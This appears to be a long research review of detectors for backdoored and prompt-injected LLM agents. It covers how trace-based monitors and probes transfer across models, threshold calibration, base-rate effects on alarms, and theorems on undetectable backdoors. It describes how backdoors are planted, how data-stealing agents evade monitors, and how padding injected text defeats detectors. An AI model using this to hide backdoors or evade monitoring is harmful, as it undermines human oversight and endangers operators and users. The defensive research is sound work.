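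| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 93.0% | 92.9% | 92.9% |

For GPT-5.1, for example, a recall of 85% means the detector correctly flags 85 of 100 attacked traces. At a precision of 79.6%, it also raises about 22 false alarms. If there are also 100 clean traces, it correctly clears about 78 of them, so its accuracy is 81.6%. The average accuracy over the six models is 92.9%, but Sanna gives the overall accuracy as 90.6%.

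Some of the percentages also don't match the size of the test. With 20 attacked traces per model, recall can only be a multiple of 5%, so 92.5% for Claude and 90.5% for Grok are impossible. An accuracy of 54.0% is impossible on 40 traces, since 21 correct verdicts give 52.5% and 22 give 55%. An overall accuracy of 89.8% or 90.6% is likewise impossible on 240 traces. Averaging over several random splits could produce all of these values, but Sanna describes a single split with a fixed random seed.

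The reported effect sizes are also hard to reconcile with the reported averages. Sanna reports that agents with poisoned prompts read an average of 12.3 files, compared with 2.1 in clean runs. But Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, is only 0.33 for the strongest feature on any model. For a difference of 10.2 files to give 0.33 or less, the standard deviation would have to be at least 31 files, about 15 times the clean average. A few runs with hundreds of file reads could cause this. Mixing in the tool attacks, which may not change the number of files read, would also shrink the effect. If they made up half the attacked traces, the required standard deviation would still be about 15 files.

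Effects this small also fit poorly with the detectors' high accuracy. Sanna says the detectors combine many weak signals. On Llama, the strongest feature has an effect size of 0.325. If all 51 features were that strong, independent and normally distributed, the best possible combination would be about 88% accurate, yet Sanna reports 100%. A random forest can use patterns that don't show up in averages, so 100% accuracy isn't impossible, but it needs an explanation.

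The descriptions of the features are also inconsistent. In Sanna's text, four features have a CV above 0.8, but in the table of groups, eight are at or above that level. Two of the four, which measure variation in delays and the presence of long delays, don't appear in the paper's list of ten timing features.

These discrepancies don't prove that the main result is wrong. Several could come from mistakes in describing the procedure, and all are far smaller than the drop from 92.7% to 49.2%. Checking the code and traces should settle most of these questions. The preprint links to a public repository for both, although Sanna's journal version says that the dataset is available on request.

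### Training on five models and testing on a sixth

*OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of ordinary agent errors, includes the kind of test that Sanna's remedies lack. The researchers collected 31,264 runs by agents built on six language models and labelled those in which the agent did something unreliable along the way, such as ignoring an error or writing to an outside file before checking its facts. In many of these runs, the agent still completed the task. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion weights, to detect such behaviour in a run.

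The detector's F1 score on runs by gpt-oss-20B fell slightly, from 0.793 to 0.767, when the researchers left all of that model's runs out of the training data. This test probably isolates the effect of changing the model better than most others, because all six models worked on the same collection of tasks with the same agent software. The researchers had also converted the logs to a common format, which removes some superficial differences between models.

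The result is limited evidence about backdoors because it covers only one left-out model and no attacker was trying to hide the errors. The detector was also trained on five models, while each of Sanna's was trained on one. Training on several models may teach a detector to ignore patterns specific to one model, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show that this explains the gap in their results.

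Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, did train on one model and test on another, though to predict failed tasks and not attacks. They reduce each run to a sequence of activities, such as search, edit and execute, and count how often each activity follows each other one. These counts give the probability of the next activity, a, given the current state, q, which is simply the previous activity. A run of T steps then gets an average "surprise":

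CE = −(1/T) Σ log₂ P(aₜ | qₜ)

A step with a probability of 1/2 adds 1 to the sum, and a step with a probability of 1/16 adds 4. With separate counts for successful and failed runs, a run is more likely to be failing if it is less surprising by the failed-run counts than by the successful-run counts.

Cho and colleagues tested this with four language models on the customer-service tasks of tau2-bench, a successor to τ-Bench. When they trained a detector on one model and tested it on another, the average AUROC was at least 0.68 in every group of tasks, a drop of 0.05 to 0.15. Detectors transferred best from GPT-4.1 to o4-mini. They also built one map of activities from all four models' runs and found that it covered every transition in each model's runs. They take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the order of an agent's actions more than the language model does.

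That map is weaker evidence of transfer than the AUROC, because its builders had already seen all four models. It also records which transitions occur but not how often, and two models could use the same transitions at very different rates. Still, the result suggests that a detector may transfer better if it uses only the order of actions and ignores timing and wording. Sanna also found that the sequence features were the most stable group, although some may be stable only because they never vary.

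Detectors of attacks may transfer between models less well than detectors of failures. A failing agent often repeats itself or gets stuck, whichever model it uses, but the shop agent that steals customer data completes the order and makes only one extra call. The drops in performance in the two studies also aren't directly comparable, because Cho and colleagues measured AUROC and Sanna measured accuracy at a fixed threshold.

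### A new benchmark with five other models

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that read agent traces. Some evaluations tested detectors on new tasks, new tools or new kinds of anomaly, but the paper lists none that tested them on a language model left out of training. Sanna's study isn't among the eleven.

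Their own experiment changes almost everything between training and testing, including the model. They trained detectors on AgentDrift, 12,536 synthetic runs generated by Llama 3.3 70B, and tested them on recorded AgentDojo runs from two versions of GPT-4, two versions of Gemini, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks were prompt injections in tool results, so none of the models had a backdoor. The table compares each detector's AUROC on AgentDojo with that of the same kind of detector trained on other AgentDojo tasks.

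| What the detector reads | Trained on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Ten measures of behaviour, such as run length | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| The same, plus counts of each tool | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| The order of tool calls, plus the ten measures | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Embeddings of each step | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| All the words in the run | 0.520 | 0.996 |

Every detector trained on AgentDrift performed at about the level of chance. The results are AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold, so adjusting the thresholds wouldn't have helped. The detectors' scores no longer separated positive cases from negative ones. We can't tell whether Sanna's detectors failed in the same way, because the reported figures are accuracies, which vary with the threshold.

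The change of language model isn't necessarily the cause of the drop in performance. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools also occur in AgentDrift, and attacks are built and labelled differently in the two collections. Abbasi and colleagues tested the effect of new tools separately by holding out one of AgentDrift's five subject areas, with all its tools, and keeping the language model the same. The AUROC of the detector that reads the order of tool calls fell to between 0.639 and 0.736, and the other detectors' scores stayed higher. New tools and a new subject therefore explain part of the loss for some detectors, but not the fall to chance. The rest could come from the new models, the new attacks, the labels or the way the runs were produced.

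There is good evidence that a detector's results depend on how the runs were produced. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" occurs in 74.2% of clean training runs and 4.6% of attacked ones, because the generator used different templates for the two. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases from the attacks occur in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in no clean run. A detector that reads all the words can score almost perfectly on either collection by learning these clues, but they are useless on the other.

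The results for detectors trained on AgentDojo don't show whether a detector works on a new model either. Abbasi and colleagues split the runs by user task, so the same five models appeared in both the training and test data. GPT-4o runs also accounted for 81.3% of the successful attacks, which leaves few examples from the other four models for an experiment that holds one model out of training.

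One detector did work on AgentDojo without training on either collection. AlignmentCheck, part of the LlamaFirewall guardrail, has a language model read the user's request and the agent's actions so far, then judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. Its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Adjusting for GPT-4o's large share of the attacks raised the AUROC with Llama to 0.940, so the result isn't due only to GPT-4o.

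AlignmentCheck avoids the transfer problem because it has no classifier fitted to a particular model's traces. But its developer, Meta, had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so the score may be somewhat optimistic. With Llama as the judge and the released alarm rule, it also flagged 17.3% of clean runs. Abbasi and colleagues didn't try it on agents with backdoors in their weights. The shop agent's theft serves a goal that the customer didn't set, which is what AlignmentCheck is meant to detect, but the judge might accept the call as routine logging.

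### Backdoors in the weights

For backdoors trained into a model, the evidence of transfer comes from methods that don't use execution traces. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses sparse autoencoder features to detect several kinds of backdoor, including ones that remove safety rules, cause refusals or produce unsafe advice for certain countries. The best single feature had an AUROC of 0.780 on Qwen3-14B, 0.797 on Qwen3-32B, 0.813 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.868 on Gemma 3 12B. Simpler activation directions and a weight-based method were less consistent.

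The paper interprets this as a sign that different backdoors leave a common pattern inside a model. Such a pattern would let an auditor who knows one backdoor look for others. But a feature from Qwen can't be applied directly to Llama, so the scores show only that similar features are informative in three model families.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* comes closer to moving a finished detector from one model family to another. It set the alarm threshold for its behavioural test using adapters for a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, at a level that gave no false alarms on them. Without any adjustment, the test then made four correct decisions out of four on a Llama model with 1 billion weights. This is promising, but guessing would get all four right one time in sixteen, and four decisions are too few to give a reliable error rate.

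The Llama backdoor may also have been easier to find. On Qwen, prompts that cited an RFC (a document that defines an internet standard) had an average attack rate of 0.92, while prompts with similar citations of other authorities had a rate of 0.20. On Llama, the backdoor responded to a much wider range of prompts, with average rates above 0.10 in nine categories. Testers who don't know the trigger have more chances to activate a backdoor like that. In another model family, the same threshold might miss a backdoor that responds only to its exact trigger.

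## Why do detectors fail on a new model, and what repairs them?

A detector trained on one language model can fail on another for three reasons. The new model may shift all the detector's scores up or down, which leaves the threshold in the wrong place. An attack may look different on the new model. The detector may also have learned something unrelated to attacks, such as the speed of a server or the type of task. The easiest repair, setting a new threshold from clean runs, solves only the first problem. Nobody appears to have measured these repairs on backdoored agents that switch language models, so most of the evidence comes from changes of task or tool and from detectors of ordinary failures.

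### When only the threshold is wrong

Suppose a detector's scores on model A follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. Clean runs centre on 0 and attacked runs on 2. With equal numbers of each, a threshold of 1 gives 84% accuracy. On model B the centres are 3 and 5. The two groups are as far apart as before, so the AUROC is 0.92 on both models. But the old threshold now flags 98% of the clean runs, and accuracy falls to 51%. Moving the threshold to 4 restores accuracy to 84%.

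Accuracy near 50% therefore doesn't show that the signal is lost. The table adds two models on which the old threshold does about as badly as on model B, but for different reasons.

| Model | Centre of clean scores | Centre of attacked scores | AUROC | Accuracy at the old threshold | Best accuracy at any threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0.92 | 84% | 84% |
| B | 3 | 5 | 0.92 | 51% | 84% |
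| C | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| D | 5 | 3 | 0.08 | 49% | 50% |

On model C the scores contain no information about attacks. On model D clean runs usually score higher than attacked ones, so reversing the verdicts would give 84% again, but the operator would need some attacked runs to know that the verdicts should be reversed. Any mixture of B, C and D could produce the 49.2% average accuracy of Sanna's detectors on other models, and only their AUROCs would show which explanation is right.

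Misplaced thresholds occur in practice. When Fernandez Arias and colleagues changed the tools, one of their detectors had an F1 of 0.000 despite an AUROC of 0.864. *TMT* (2026) gives another example, with backdoors in the weights of a model that controls a robot. The backdoor redirects the robot to a different goal when a certain object is in view. STRIP, a detector that alters the input and measures how the model's predictions respond, had an AUROC of 0.940 on new tasks but caught only 4% of triggered runs. With access to clean runs from all the tasks, STRIP had a similar AUROC of 0.949 but caught 80.4% of triggered runs, with false alarms on 3% of clean runs.

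Abbasi and colleagues found the cause of one such shift. One of their detectors counts the calls to each tool that appeared in its training data. In a new subject area all the tools are new, so every count is zero. These zero counts raised every run's score by the same amount, enough to multiply the estimated odds of an attack by five to seven. Few training runs had tool counts that raised the score as much. The false-alarm rate, which had been 12% to 32% depending on the subject, rose to between 50% and 72%.

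### When the attack looks different

Moving the final threshold doesn't help if the detector's rule no longer separates clean runs from backdoored ones. Suppose a decision tree splits runs by whether any step took longer than 3 seconds, and every run on the new model has such a step. All the runs then take the same branch, whatever delay the attack adds. The delay may still be a good clue on the new model, but this tree can't use it.

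Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found a similar failure with probes. They run the same few hundred reference inputs, called anchors, through every model. They then describe a new input x by the angle between its activations and those of each anchor a:

angle = arccos[ h(x) · h(a) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(a)‖) ]

With 300 anchors, each input becomes a list of 300 angles, however many activations the model has. A probe trained on these lists works on any model without the fitted map that other transfer methods need. The table gives the AUROC of probes moved to new models, first among the models used for development and then to three others.

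| What the probe predicts | Development group | OLMo 3 7B | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer to a trivia question | 0.896 | 0.902 | 0.936 | 0.944 |
| An unsafe reply, BeaverTails prompts | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.630 | 0.575 |
| An unsafe reply, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.836 | 0.876 | 0.726 | 0.669 |
| A correct solution to a maths problem | 0.780 | (in the group) | (in the group) | 0.524 |

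On maths problems, the transferred probe did little better than guessing on GPT-OSS, but a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached an AUROC of about 0.785, so the new model contained information that the old probe missed. A low AUROC after transfer therefore doesn't prove that attacks are undetectable on the new model. Checking this requires training a detector on that model.

None of these probes was used to detect backdoors. The safety results are the closest to that task, and they varied most between models. The BeaverTails figures are imprecise because the three newer models gave unsafe replies to at most 4.8% of the prompts.

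### When the detector learned something else

Abbasi and colleagues found that their behavioural detectors relied heavily on the length of tool results. In AgentDrift, attacked runs have shorter results even at steps where nothing malicious happens, which suggests that the difference comes from how the data was generated and not from the attacks. When they added 1,200 characters to the attacker's injected text, one detector's recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. In AgentDojo, attacked runs have slightly longer results than clean ones, so a detector that treats shorter results as a sign of attack would tend to suspect the clean runs instead.

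A detector can also depend on a model other than the agent's. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested detectors of failed customer-service runs in which a second language model played the customer. A detector that compared the text of the agent's messages with earlier successful runs had an AUROC of 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when an open model did, although the agent's model hadn't changed. The AUROC of a detector based on the agent's activations changed little, from 0.781 to 0.810.

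A researcher can identify a cue like this by keeping the agent's model fixed and changing only the suspected cue. For the timing differences in Sanna's experiment, that would mean running the same model on two servers. If the detector fails on the second server, the language model isn't the cause.

### Five repairs

The repairs differ mainly in how much data they require from the new model.

| Repair | Data needed from the new model | Cause it addresses | How it can fail |
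|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Clean runs | Shifted scores | The clean runs differ from normal use |
| Standardised features | Clean runs | Shifts in individual features | The attack's effect doesn't grow with normal variation |
| Fewer features | None | Irrelevant cues | The discarded features held the useful signal |
| Training on several families | None | Cues specific to one model | The new model is unlike all the others |
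| A few labelled attacks | Clean and attacked runs | A signal that differs or is reversed | The real attack is unlike the examples |

#### A new threshold

The operator chooses a false-alarm rate, runs the agent on ordinary tasks, and sets the threshold at the score that this share of the clean runs exceeds. On model B, a 5% false-alarm rate puts the threshold at about 4.6, where the detector catches 64% of attacks. At a 1% rate, it catches 37%. The operator can't measure the share of attacks caught without attacked runs.

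A threshold set from a small sample of clean runs is unreliable. Suppose an operator aims for 10% false alarms and uses the second-highest score from 20 clean runs as the threshold. In 90% of such samples, the true false-alarm rate would be between about 2% and 22%. With 200 runs and the 20th-highest score, the range narrows to about 7% to 14%.

The clean runs also have to resemble normal use. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) set one threshold for 5% false alarms using a filtered set of 393 clean rounds of communication, but the false alarm rate on all 1,024 test rounds was 14.06%. *ConfGuard* (2026), which monitors maintenance agents, found that setting thresholds one time window at a time is also a problem. The monitor leaves rejected windows out of its history, so one false alarm can lead to more. Calibrating on complete runs, with the monitor operating as it will in use,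 is therefore safer.

Abbasi and colleagues tried a version that doesn't require knowing which runs are clean. They set each threshold so that the detector raised alarms on 200 unlabelled runs from the new subject area as often as it had in the original test. The detector that counts tools still flagged 22% to 31% of clean runs on average. The detector that reads the order of tool calls caught only 12% to 27% of attacks when the researchers assumed that 2% of runs were attacked. It also ranked runs less accurately than before, which changing the threshold can't fix.

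#### Standardised features

Standardising replaces each feature x with its distance from the clean average on the same model:

z = (x − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation over that model's clean runs. Suppose steps on one model take 2 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and steps on another take 6 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A 4-second step on the first model and a 12-second step on the second both have a z of 4. This works if the attack triples or doubles the time on every model. If a compromised tool instead adds a fixed 2 seconds, z is 4 on the first model and only 1.3 on the second.

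Sanna standardised the features but doesn't describe using separate averages for each language model. The existing traces would be enough to try it.

Naagarajan and Streif measured the effect on a detector that does little besides standardise. It standardises each of the agent's activations against trusted successful runs, combines the results into one distance per step, and uses the largest distance as the run's score. When they made the agent choose its words more randomly, the AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793 with the old averages and recovered to 0.814 with new ones. This change was much milder than switching to a new language model, and differences this small could be partly due to chance.

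Computing the averages took surprisingly few runs. The AUROC was 0.842 with 21 successful runs and still 0.803 with three. Mixing failed runs into the trusted set until they made up 30% of it didn't lower the AUROC, although the text-based detector's AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.753. Checking for attacks is harder, because a tool that was malicious from the beginning would affect all the "clean" runs, and its behaviour would then count as normal.

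#### Fewer features

*Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) studied detectors that had partly learned to count line breaks. Standardising the formatting of the training text lowered scores on text similar to the training data, but it raised the average F1 from 0.333 to 0.652 for detectors trained on scientific papers and tested on other kinds of text.

Removing features can also remove the part of a detector that transfers. In one detector from Fernandez Arias and colleagues, that part was length, and removing it hurt the detector when the tools changed. Keeping only the features that are stable across models isn't enough either, as Sanna's results show.

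A detector's features can matter more than the model it was trained on. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) moved two detectors of false statements, unchanged, between Gemma, Llama and Ministral models. One beat the new model's own confidence score in 17 of 18 transfers, and the other in only 7. That score is a useful baseline because an operator could use it without transferring a detector.

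#### Training on several families

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested this repair on agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. It trained detectors on customer-service runs, leaving out one of eight language models at a time. The average AUROC on the left-out model was 0.913. The lowest was 0.847, for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose wording for such claims was rare in the other models' runs. On a second collection of tasks, with four models, the average was 0.856.

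These results are encouraging for training on several model families, but false claims of success appear in the agent's own words, whereas an attacker can make a theft much less visible. Sanna never tested the pooled detector on a model left out of its training data.

Researchers can also expose a detector to unfamiliar inputs without collecting more data. Abbasi and colleagues randomly replaced a fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training. When they later hid all the tool names, the ordinary detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%, while this detector's stayed between 5% and 7%. Its AUROC still fell from 0.943 to 0.794, so the training preserved the alarm threshold better than the detector's ability to rank backdoored cases above clean ones.

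#### A few labelled attacks

Attacked runs on the new model are the only direct way to discover a reversed signal like the one on model D. An operator can produce these runs by installing a harmless imitation of a malicious tool. To produce them for backdoors in the weights, someone would have to train a poisoned copy of the new model, which is impossible if the provider doesn't allow it.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) gave three language-model judges 14 labelled sessions as examples. When the examples covered every kind of attack in the test, the judges had AUROCs between 0.811 and 0.842. Leaving out the kind of attack under test affected the smallest judge most. Its AUROC was 0.725, while the largest judge still scored 0.832. The study varied the kind of attack but not the language model behind the agent.

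Labelled failures don't always help much. Naagarajan and Streif combined three signals with equal weights, without using any failed runs, and got an AUROC of 0.859. Using labelled failures to choose the weights raised it only to 0.862.

### Updates and hidden models

A new version of the same model can cause any of these problems. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that probes usually still worked after a model's weights were compressed, but fine-tuning with adapters often broke them. The information they relied on was usually still in the activations, but in a slightly different direction. The paper recommends rechecking probes after any change to the weights, trying to realign them without labels, and retraining those that still fail. Bakker and Louizos report that their angle-based probes survived fine-tuning better than ordinary ones.

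Detectors have more trouble with larger changes between model generations. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, detectors trained on 2024 runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an AUROC of 0.73 on newer models. The newer runs also came from a revised set of tasks, so the change of models may not explain the whole drop. Sanna recommends retraining detectors every three months and after every major update, but the experiment included only one version of each model, so it provides no evidence for that interval.

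An operator who rents a model may not know when the provider updates it. Running the same clean tasks every day would help, because a sudden shift in their scores means that something has changed. The operator still couldn't tell from the shift whether the cause was an update, a slower server or an attack.

Some services send each request to whichever model is cheapest or available, and don't always report which one answered. When they don't, a detector that uses the model's name lacks an input, as Sanna acknowledges, and the operator can't set a threshold for each model. A common threshold can look acceptable in the combined figures while giving almost no protection for some models. If a router divides requests equally between models A and B from the earlier example, and the operator accepts 16% false alarms overall, the threshold is about 3.5. The detector then catches 94% of attacks on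 B but only 7% on A, and nearly all the false alarms come from B. The simplest solution is to choose a service that records the model and version for each request, or to turn routing off for sensitive work.

### Leaving out a whole family

The decisive test is to train a detector on several model families and try it on one that played no part in building it. It has five steps:

1. Leave out every model in one family. In Sanna's data, it would be prudent to leave out both OpenAI models together.
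2. Choose the features, settings and threshold using only the other families.
3. Test the detector on the missing family, and report the AUROC as well as recall and false alarms at the old threshold.
4. Set a new threshold on half of that family's clean runs, then measure recall and false alarms on the rest of its runs. Repeat this with standardised features.
5. Train a separate detector on the missing family to see how well one could do there.

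If the AUROC is high and step 4 restores recall, the threshold was the problem. If the AUROC is low but the detector from step 5 works, the new model has a usable signal that the old detector missed. If neither works, those features probably aren't informative on that family. All the models should do the same tasks with the same tools, preferably on the same servers, so that only the language model changes.

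*Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) followed much of this procedure in a study of language models trained on their own output. It left out GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 and SmolLM2 in turn, and chose among 15 pairs of features using only the two remaining families. The average AUROC was 0.935. But the researchers had already examined all three families when they designed this test, and they describe it as a check on their main results. A stricter version would use a family they hadn't examined.

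Researchers should report recall at a fixed false-alarm rate because AUROC can hide large failures. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that compare each prompt with a set of reference prompts. On a Mistral model, changing the reference prompts moved the detection rate for one kind of attack from 0% to 100%, while the overall AUROC changed relatively little. Researchers should therefore repeat step 4 with several random samples of clean runs and give the results for each family and type of attack.

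The test also needs more data than most studies of agents have collected. With Sanna's 20 clean test traces per model, one false alarm changes the rate by 5 percentage points. To check a false-alarm rate of 1%, researchers would need at least several hundred clean runs from the missing family, beyond those used to set the threshold.

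## What do an alarm and a clean result prove?

When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms are false, even if the detector did well in tests. A clean result rules out only the backdoors that the check can find. Cryptographers have proved that no practical test can find every backdoor, although their strongest results don't cover the language models that agents normally use. An operator who can't tell whether an agent has a backdoor can still limit what the agent could do if it were compromised.

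### When most alarms are false

Sanna considers an agent that handles 10,000 sessions a day, 1% of them attacks. A detector with a recall of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 7.1% would catch 93 of the 100 attacks, but it would also flag about 703 of the 9,900 clean sessions. Only 93 of its roughly 796 alarms, or 11.7%, would be real. In Sanna's test, where half the traces were attacks, 92.9% of the same detector's alarms were real.

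The general formula is

precision = p·r / [p·r + (1 − p)·f]

where p is the share of sessions that are attacks, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate. If only 0.01% of sessions are attacks, the operator should expect one attack and about 710 false alarms a day, so roughly one alarm in 760 is real. An analyst who spent five minutes on each alarm would need 59 hours to get through a single day's alarms.

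For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.94% if 1% of sessions are attacks, and 0.0093% if 0.01% are. By the 3/N rule, confirming the lower rate would take about 32,000 clean sessions with no false alarms, but Sanna's test set had about 120 clean traces.

The daily total of alarms can be informative even when a single alarm means little. On a day without attacks, this detector would raise about 710 alarms. If its errors on clean sessions are independent, the total would usually stay within about 50 of that number. On a day with 100 attacks, the total would rise to about 796.

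Attacks may also come in bursts. Matsuoka points out that agents with the same compromised component can fail together, for instance when one email reaches them all. An average attack rate of 1% of sessions could mean about a month without attacks, followed by a day when a third of sessions are attacks. On that day, 87% of the alarms would be real.

### Adding a second check

An operator can send every alarm to a second check and act only if both agree. Suppose the second check has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the two checks err independently, about 84 attacks and 35 false alarms a day remain, so 70% of the alarms are real, but missed attacks rise from 7 to 16 a day. If only 0.01% of sessions are attacks, there are still about 42 false alarms for every real one.

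The two checks are probably not independent if they read the same trace. For example, a shop's agent might legitimately collect many customer records and send them to an outside accountant, and both checks would flag this as theft. In the worst case, the first check flags every clean session that the second one flags. The second check flags 5% of the 9,900 clean sessions, so 495 of the first check's 703 false alarms would remain.

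| Rule for raising an alarm | Attacks flagged | Clean sessions flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 93 | 703 | 11.7% |
| Both checks agree, independent errors | 84 | 35 | 70% |
| Both checks agree, same clean sessions confuse both | 84 | 495 | 14% |
| Either check is enough, independent errors | 99 | 1,163 | 8% |

Both checks may also miss the same attack if it leaves little in the trace. A second check is likely to add more information if it uses different evidence, such as the operator's own network logs or a rerun of the session in isolation. The operator should measure the second check's error rates on sessions that the first has flagged, because its rates on all sessions don't show how often it repeats the first check's mistakes.

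### How much silence is worth

With the first detector and 1% of sessions under attack, 9,204 sessions a day raise no alarm, and 7 of them are attacks. A session that passes has a 0.08% chance of being an attack, down from 1%. This reduction is useful but depends on the 93% recall. If the detector caught only 30% of a particular attacker's sessions, a session that passed would still have a 0.76% chance of being an attack.

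An attacker who knows how a detector works can design an attack to avoid it. Most published recall figures come from attacks that were not designed to evade detection. Sanna explicitly assumes that attackers won't try to evade the detector and calls this a significant limitation. When researchers tested harder versions of an attack, detectors often did much worse. In the study by Fernandez Arias and colleagues, for example, one detector's recall fell from 99.5% to 44.4%.

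The false-alarm rate is more dependable than published recall, because it is measured on clean sessions, which the attacker doesn't control. Published recall is probably optimistic unless the researchers also tested attackers who knew how the detector worked. Keeping the detector's design secret might help for a while, but security researchers generally assume that an attacker will learn it.

### What the theorems on undetectable backdoors prove

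Better tests can't always solve this problem, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They studied classifiers, such as a model that approves or rejects loans. With their backdoor, anyone who has a secret key can slightly change any application to get the verdict they want. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which is true of nearly any test someone could run in practice.

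Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) later extended this work to other kinds of model in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, as did Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*.

| Source | What the auditor can examine | Models covered | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
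| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Answers to queries | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | All weights and the training data | Certain networks with one hidden layer of random features | Certain lattice or graph problems are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | All weights | Obfuscated networks; language models, given a way to hide messages in text | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
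| Bogdanov and colleagues | All weights | Deep networks that meet three conditions | None |

A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid, and some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on these problems being hard. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs the scrambled version came from.

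In their most general result, Goldwasser and colleagues show that any classifier can be given a backdoor that is hidden from queries. A tester without the key can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Sending more test prompts to a rented model therefore can't guarantee that it is clean. But they didn't try to hide this backdoor from someone who can read the weights, so inspecting the model's files might still reveal it.

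The results for auditors with full access are narrower. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 theorem requires a network whose weights come from a known random distribution, and pre-trained models don't meet that condition. For networks that do, the threat looks practical. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built such a backdoor with ordinary numerical software and found no difference from clean models in their statistical tests. They didn't try to reproduce the proof that detection is hard.

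Kalavasis and colleagues cover far more models, but they assume that honest developers also obfuscate theirs. Known obfuscation methods are much too slow for developers to do this, and the researchers call their constructions purely theoretical.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result, which holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. The distributions of clean and backdoored models differ by at most ε, which is roughly √(m/n) if the first layer compresses n inputs to m numbers. If ε is 0.01, an auditor who receives a clean or a backdoored model with equal probability can guess correctly at most 50.5% of the time. The result requires a random first layer that training leaves unchanged, later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and inputs that are whole numbers in a limited range. Language models normally learn their first layer, so they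 don't meet the first condition. The backdoor also differs from a hidden instruction to steal data, because it lets its owner find different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical.

None of these theorems covers an ordinary language model that is released without obfuscation and whose weights the auditor can read. They rule out a test that works on every possible model, but a particular backdoor may still be easy to find. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors.

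### When a defender can recognise the trigger

Some backdoors respond to a rule that many different inputs satisfy, such as a writing style, so blocking one trigger doesn't help much. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) concludes that an attacker who can only poison training data can't make such a rule both easy to plant and practically impossible to reconstruct if the rule enters training only through the labels on the examples. Training has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training procedure.

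Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights and found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but resisted reconstruction. In practice, the examples are hard to get. Boisvert and colleagues needed about 100 poisoned runs to plant their backdoor, so an operator might need a similar number of recorded thefts to reconstruct a comparably complex rule. The theorem also assumes someone has identified the triggered examples, so it doesn't show how to discover that a model has a backdoor.

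It also doesn't apply to attackers who edit weights directly. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, the researchers planted a backdoor by modifying fewer than ten rarely active neurons. One of them, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, said that AI agents can spot such changes but no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt.

A monitor has an easier task than a scanner, because it only has to recognise a trigger when one arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this as a game against an attacker who knows the defender's method:

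1. The attacker chooses a clean model and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance selects one of those inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker changes the model's answer on the trigger and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the changed model with the trigger, and must tell which.

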